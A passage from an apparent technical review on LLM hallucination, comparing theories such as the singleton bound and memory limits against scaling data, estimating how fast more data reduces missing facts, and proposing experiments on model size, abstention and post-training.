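Agreement with the transcript also doesn't make a statement true. Karpowicz argues that software can certify whether evidence supports an answer, but that people have to decide what counts as evidence. The transcript may contain "fifty milligrams" where the patient said "fifteen", or the patient may have misremembered the dose. A faithful note repeats either mistake and passes the check. The doctor therefore has to compare doses, allergies and negative findings with what she knows about the patient, and look for omissions. She can't check only the flagged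 statements, because with the detector in the example above, about 14% of notes with 30 statements would contain a false one that it hadn't flagged.

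## Comparing the theories' predictions with the scaling data

No theory yet predicts how many false answers a model will give after its developer adds parameters or data. Some accounts concern what a model can recall, and others concern whether it answers when it can't recall the fact, but a forecast needs both. For example, if scaling raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, the share of questions the model doesn't answer correctly falls from 60% to 40%. False answers then become rarer only if the hallucination rate, which is the share of those questions that the model answers falsely instead of declining, rises by less than half.

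### What each account predicts

Some of the entries below are inferences from the theories, because few researchers state their predictions in this form.

| Account | More parameters | More data | Grading that penalises errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton bound | Same minimum error rate | Lower minimum, because the text misses fewer facts | The model can escape the bound by abstaining |
| Limited memory | The model accepts fewer false claims | The model accepts more false claims if the text adds new facts to store | The model accepts fewer false claims but rejects more true ones |
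| Recall laws | More correct answers | More correct answers about facts that the text repeats | No prediction |
| Incentive argument | No prediction | No prediction | Fewer false answers and more abstentions |
| Compounding errors | Fewer initial errors, but each still leads to others | Fewer initial errors if the model learns more facts | Fewer later errors if the model abstains instead of making the first |

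Compounding may affect the level of errors more than their trend. Chakrabarti measured an error rate 20 points higher for claims that follow a false claim than for claims that follow a true one. If each claim depended only on the one before it, this gap would make the error rate in a long answer 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times what it would be without compounding. A larger model with the same gap would make fewer errors, but compounding would still multiply its error rate by 1.25.

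The rows don't combine into a single forecast. The singleton bound doesn't depend on parameter count, so it gives the same minimum for a billion-parameter model as for a trillion-parameter one. The recall laws don't account for abstention, and two models with equal recall can have very different error rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. Llama described 30.0% falsely and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%.

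The incentive argument implies that penalties should reduce guessing, but not by how much. A penalty of 1 could remove a tenth of false answers or nine-tenths. The computability proofs are not in the table because they don't predict a rate.

### How fast more data reduces the missing mass

Data affect the singleton bound mainly through the singleton rate, and the theorem doesn't determine how quickly that rate falls as the data grow. We can work that out if we assume how often each fact occurs. One such assumption is that a random mention in the text concerns the k-th most common fact with probability pₖ = c · k^−a, where a is above 1 and c makes the probabilities add up to 1.

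1. In n mentions, fact k should appear about n · pₖ times. The text probably includes it if that number is above 1, which is true for ranks up to K = (c · n)^(1/a).
2. The missing mass is roughly the total probability of all facts beyond rank K, which is proportional to K^−(a−1).
3. Replacing K with (c · n)^(1/a) gives

missing mass ∝ n^−(1 − 1/a)

The sharp cut-off at K is a simplification, but an exact calculation changes only the constant factor. The singleton rate falls at the same pace, since on average it differs from the missing mass by at most 1/n.

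For a value of a, Smith and colleagues offer 1.24, which they estimated from 65,026 scholarly concepts in OpenAlex. The exponent in the formula is then about 0.19. Ten times more data leaves about 64% of the missing mass, and halving it takes about 36 times more data. Small changes in a make a large difference:

| Exponent a | Missing mass left after ten times more data | Data needed to halve it |
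|---|---|---|
| 1.083 | 84% | ≈8,500 times as much |
| 1.18 | 70% | ≈94 times as much |
| 1.24 | 64% | ≈36 times as much |
| 1.30 | 59% | ≈20 times as much |
| 2 | 32% | 4 times as much |

Under the theory of Michaud and colleagues, Pythia's loss curves imply the first value. A second estimate by Smith and colleagues is 1.23, with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 1.30.

All these numbers are illustrative, because Smith and colleagues measured scholarly concepts rather than facts in pretraining text. Even among those concepts, *a* ranged from about 1 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for niche topics. There is some evidence that names in real training text also follow a power law. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training data of OLMo 2 13B, which its developer publishes. A few countries,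 such as the United States and France, appeared very often, and most appeared far less. But even the rarest country is much better known than a private person's birthday, so we can learn little from these counts about the tail that matters most.

If the list of facts were infinite and a were exactly 1.24, the missing mass would be about 7.5% after a million mentions, 2% after a billion and 0.5% after a trillion. Real models also fail to learn many facts they have seen. If a model could recall a fact only after seeing it 100 times, about 5% of the probability would remain unlearned after a billion total mentions, instead of 2%. Each tenfold increase in data would still reduce that share to about 64% of its previous value, so slow learning would raise the error rate without changing the proportion by which it falls.

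For a perfectly calibrated model, this curve may approximate the error rate itself, not just its minimum. Das and Srivastava point out that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, such a model's error rate roughly equals the missing mass if true statements are rare enough among the plausible ones. A developer could then use the power law to forecast the base model's error rate on arbitrary facts, though the forecast would not apply to an assistant that abstains.

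### A joint theory of data and memory

The closest thing to a joint theory comes from Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*. They treat text as a mixture of grammar, which has a fixed size, and knowledge, which keeps growing. A random process generates the knowledge one statement at a time. If the first n − 1 statements cover K distinct facts, the next statement concerns a new fact with probability

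(β + α · K) / (n − 1 + β)

Otherwise it repeats an old fact, and facts that have come up often are more likely to come up again. Here α and β are constants, with α between 0 and 1. The number of distinct facts grows roughly as n^α, so the probability of a new fact, which is the missing mass, falls as n^−(1−α). Since α equals 1/a in this process, the result matches the one above.

Pan and colleagues prove that an ideal learner's excess loss from knowledge falls at least as fast as n^−(1−α), apart from logarithmic factors. The excess loss from grammar falls much faster, roughly as 1/n. A model can therefore become fluent long before it knows many rare facts.

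They also calculate that the excess loss of a model with unlimited data but only C bits of memory falls as C^−(a−1), so with a = 1.24, ten times more memory leaves about 58% of the excess. The best strategy is to use the memory for the more common facts and none of it for those beyond a certain rank. A small model may therefore get wrong a fact that appeared many times in its training text, which the singleton bound can't explain.

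To test this, Pan and colleagues trained models on invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, but made some people appear much more often than others. Larger models learned rarer people, and each model failed to learn facts that appeared below a certain frequency. When everyone appeared equally often, the loss stayed nearly flat until the models reached a critical size, then dropped sharply and levelled off again, instead of following a power law. The smooth scaling laws may therefore depend on the uneven frequencies of facts, as Michaud and colleagues supposed.

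This theory covers both data and memory, but in separate theorems with different assumptions. The data result puts no limit on memory, and the memory result assumes that whoever builds the model already knows the true distribution of facts. Pan and colleagues describe a model's failures on rare facts as hallucinations, but both results are about loss and don't determine whether a model that lacks a fact will guess or abstain.

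### Training on a database of facts

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) measured false answers directly. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters on entries from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The two training sets had about 6.5 million and 65 million entries. The researchers gave each model a subject and a relation to complete with an object, and counted its answer as false if the training set didn't list that object for that subject and relation.

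Larger models that trained for longer gave fewer false answers when the data was fixed, but a larger training set led to more false answers when model size and the number of passes were fixed. Each entry was a new fact, so more data meant more to store in the same memory. This agrees with the limited-memory account and doesn't contradict the singleton bound, which concerns facts missing from the training text. Unlike this data, ordinary text also repeats old facts as it grows, so adding more of it can improve recall.

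Even the largest and longest-trained model gave false answers to about 5% of questions whose answers were in its smaller training set. Choosing the most likely token at each step reduced this to about 1.5%. Reaching 5% took a model about ten times as large as Hoffmann and colleagues' advice implies, and at least 20 passes through the data. Those extra passes eventually made the models worse on subjects they had not seen.

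On unseen subjects, every model gave false answers at least half the time. If the facts were as arbitrary as birthdays, the rate should have been close to 100%, so the models must have inferred many of the correct answers from patterns. A singleton rate that included such guessable facts would overstate the minimum error rate.

Hron and colleagues also report that larger models' errors are harder to detect. They measured detectors by the area under the precision–recall curve. This score depends on how common errors are, although they wrote that it doesn't. A detector that flags answers at random scores about 0.5 if half the answers are false and only about 0.05 if 5% are. Some of the decline in scores they found may therefore have occurred only because larger models made fewer errors.

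### Counting facts in open training text

Testing these theories on ordinary language models requires knowing how often the training text states each fact. Researchers can find out only if the text is public, as it is for Pythia and OLMo. Even then, the count depends on the method:

- *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counts how often a subject and an object appear in the same sequence of training text. Because it searches OLMo's training batches in order, it can show what the model had seen at any stage.
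- *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) looks for both names, or their known variants, in a single sentence. A sentence that mentions the Boeing 747 and Boeing Commercial Airplanes counts as a statement of who makes the aircraft. A sentence about a Boeing executive boarding a 747 could count too.
- *LMEnt* (2025) links each mention to a particular person or thing instead of searching for a string, which it reports gives more accurate counts. Its model with 1 billion parameters recalled facts better when the text named both the subject and the object explicitly.

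The researcher also has to search the text the model was trained on. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) used counts from Dolma, a public collection of text, to study how the frequency of names affects OLMo 2's judgments of facts that should be equivalent. But *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) cautions that Dolma 1.7, which has 2.6 trillion tokens, only approximates OLMo 2's training mixture.

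These studies support the recall laws fairly well. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared six stages of OLMo's training and found that the chance of correct recall rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency. The model learned many common facts early. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained finished models further on new documents and found that they barely learned facts about rarely mentioned subjects. This was also true of OLMo, whose new documents came from the same distribution as its original training text.

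Open training text can also help trace the source of false answers. *HALoGEN* (2025) searched training text for the names of software packages that eight models had invented. For one model, about 72% of the invented names appeared in the text. Missing mass is unlikely to explain those errors, because the model may have copied the names from text that was wrong or about something else. The search is weaker evidence for the other seven models than for OLMo, the only one with public training data. In a task about pairs of people, the models' errors seldom had any basis in the text.

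*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) examined phrases that made an OLMo model produce a particular false output. The researchers compared how reliably the error recurred with how often documents containing the phrase also contained the output. They concluded that such associations are useful for tracing errors to the training text. Neither the singleton rate nor the number of bits per fact measures these associations, so a model's error rate could stay well above both theories' minimums.

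### Is the singleton bound close to the true error rate?

In the bigram models that Miao and Kearns trained, the error rate was about half the singleton rate, and the gap was consistent with miscalibration. No comparable measurement seems to exist for a large model trained on ordinary text. Such a model's error rate could be far above the bound, because the model may also forget facts, learn them slowly or repeat errors from its training text.

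Researchers could test this by adding invented people to an open training corpus. They would give each person a random birthday and use a power law to decide how often each person appears, with a list long enough that many never appear. They would then train base models of three sizes, each on three different amounts of biographical text, and ask for the birthdays of people drawn from the same distribution. They would know the singleton rate and the missing mass exactly, and could measure how far the models' output departed from the text.

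If missing facts caused most errors, all three model sizes would have similar error rates. With a = 1.24, ten times as many biographies would reduce the error rate by about 36%. If limited memory or slow learning mattered more, the larger models would make clearly fewer errors on the same text, and the smaller models' error rates would be well above the singleton rate.

### Do more parameters reduce false answers?

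Hron and colleagues found that larger models hallucinate less, but the models they tested couldn't abstain, so each extra correct answer replaced a false one. In an assistant that can abstain, an extra correct answer might only replace an "I don't know". *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that when a common association competes with a rarer one, the hallucination rate rises linearly with the logarithm of model size. For example, a model trained on many more instances of "Happy New Year" than "Happy Groundhog Day" may complete the second phrase wrongly. Both results could be correct if larger models get more facts right overall but more often replace a rare association with a common one.

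Evidence from programming suggests that size helps less with arbitrary facts. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked models for code that couldn't work, so the right response was to refuse. On requests that were impossible in theory, the hallucination rate fell from 84% for the smallest group of models to 32% for the largest. On requests that relied on plausible but nonexistent software, it fell only from 88% to 61%, and the correlation with size was not statistically significant (p = 0.059). OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, both had an overall hallucination rate of 46%.

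A decisive test would use models of several sizes with the same pretraining text and post-training. The Pythia models are a natural choice because they were all trained on the same text in the same order, although the largest has only 12 billion parameters. Researchers would group the questions by how often the text states the answer, and separate questions that have a popular wrong answer from those that don't.

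Researchers would also have to compare the models at the same answer rate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives the example of a model that attempts only 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. A second model attempts 80% and gets 90% of those right. It looks less reliable, but it might match the first if it answered only the 5% of questions where it is most confident. Researchers could have each model answer only the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of questions where it is most confident. If a larger model gave fewer false answers at each rate, the extra parameters would have reduced errors. If it could only answer more questions while giving the same number of false answers, they would have reduced omissions.

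### Can post-training remove errors without losing knowledge?

A model can avoid the singleton bound by abstaining, but the bound doesn't determine how many correct answers the model would lose. Guo and Li argue that filtering answers by confidence reduces false acceptances only by rejecting more facts. Strictly, this applies only to a model that already uses its memory as well as possible, so a less efficient model might reduce both kinds of error.

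Miao and Kearns reduced false statements by 40%, but this doesn't refute Guo and Li, because the reduction was in free writing, where a model can avoid rare subjects. Miao and Kearns repeated randomly chosen examples, and suggest that repeating only singletons might work better. That may not help with facts the training text never contained, because repetition lowers the singleton rate without reducing the missing mass.

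Training models directly to abstain still leaves many errors. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trained six models to abstain when their own probabilities were low. Their hallucination rates fell far below those of models without this training, but they still gave false answers to 39% of questions. On 36% of all questions, the model gave a false answer with too much confidence for the method to catch it.

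Changing the penalty may also have less effect than the incentive argument implies. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* cites recent studies in which models trained with different incentives answered similar shares of questions. If that holds for large assistants, developers may need to set the answer rate separately with a confidence cut-off.

Researchers could test whether post-training destroys knowledge by training copies of one model with different penalties for errors. They would also need a control copy, trained for just as long with no penalty, because ordinary training may keep raising accuracy, as it did in Miao and Kearns's experiment.

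The researchers would then ask each copy the same questions twice, once allowing it to abstain and once requiring an answer. If a penalty reduced errors when the model could abstain but left accuracy on required answers equal to the control's, the model would have become more cautious without losing knowledge. Training loss couldn't replace this test. In an experiment from *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, a model's loss kept falling or stayed low over 100 passes through a set of documents, but its factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

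If accuracy did fall when the model was required to answer, the model might still hold the facts but have learned not to state them. The researchers could test this by briefly training it to answer a separate set of questions. If its accuracy on the original questions recovered, the facts must still have been in its parameters, because the new examples didn't contain them.
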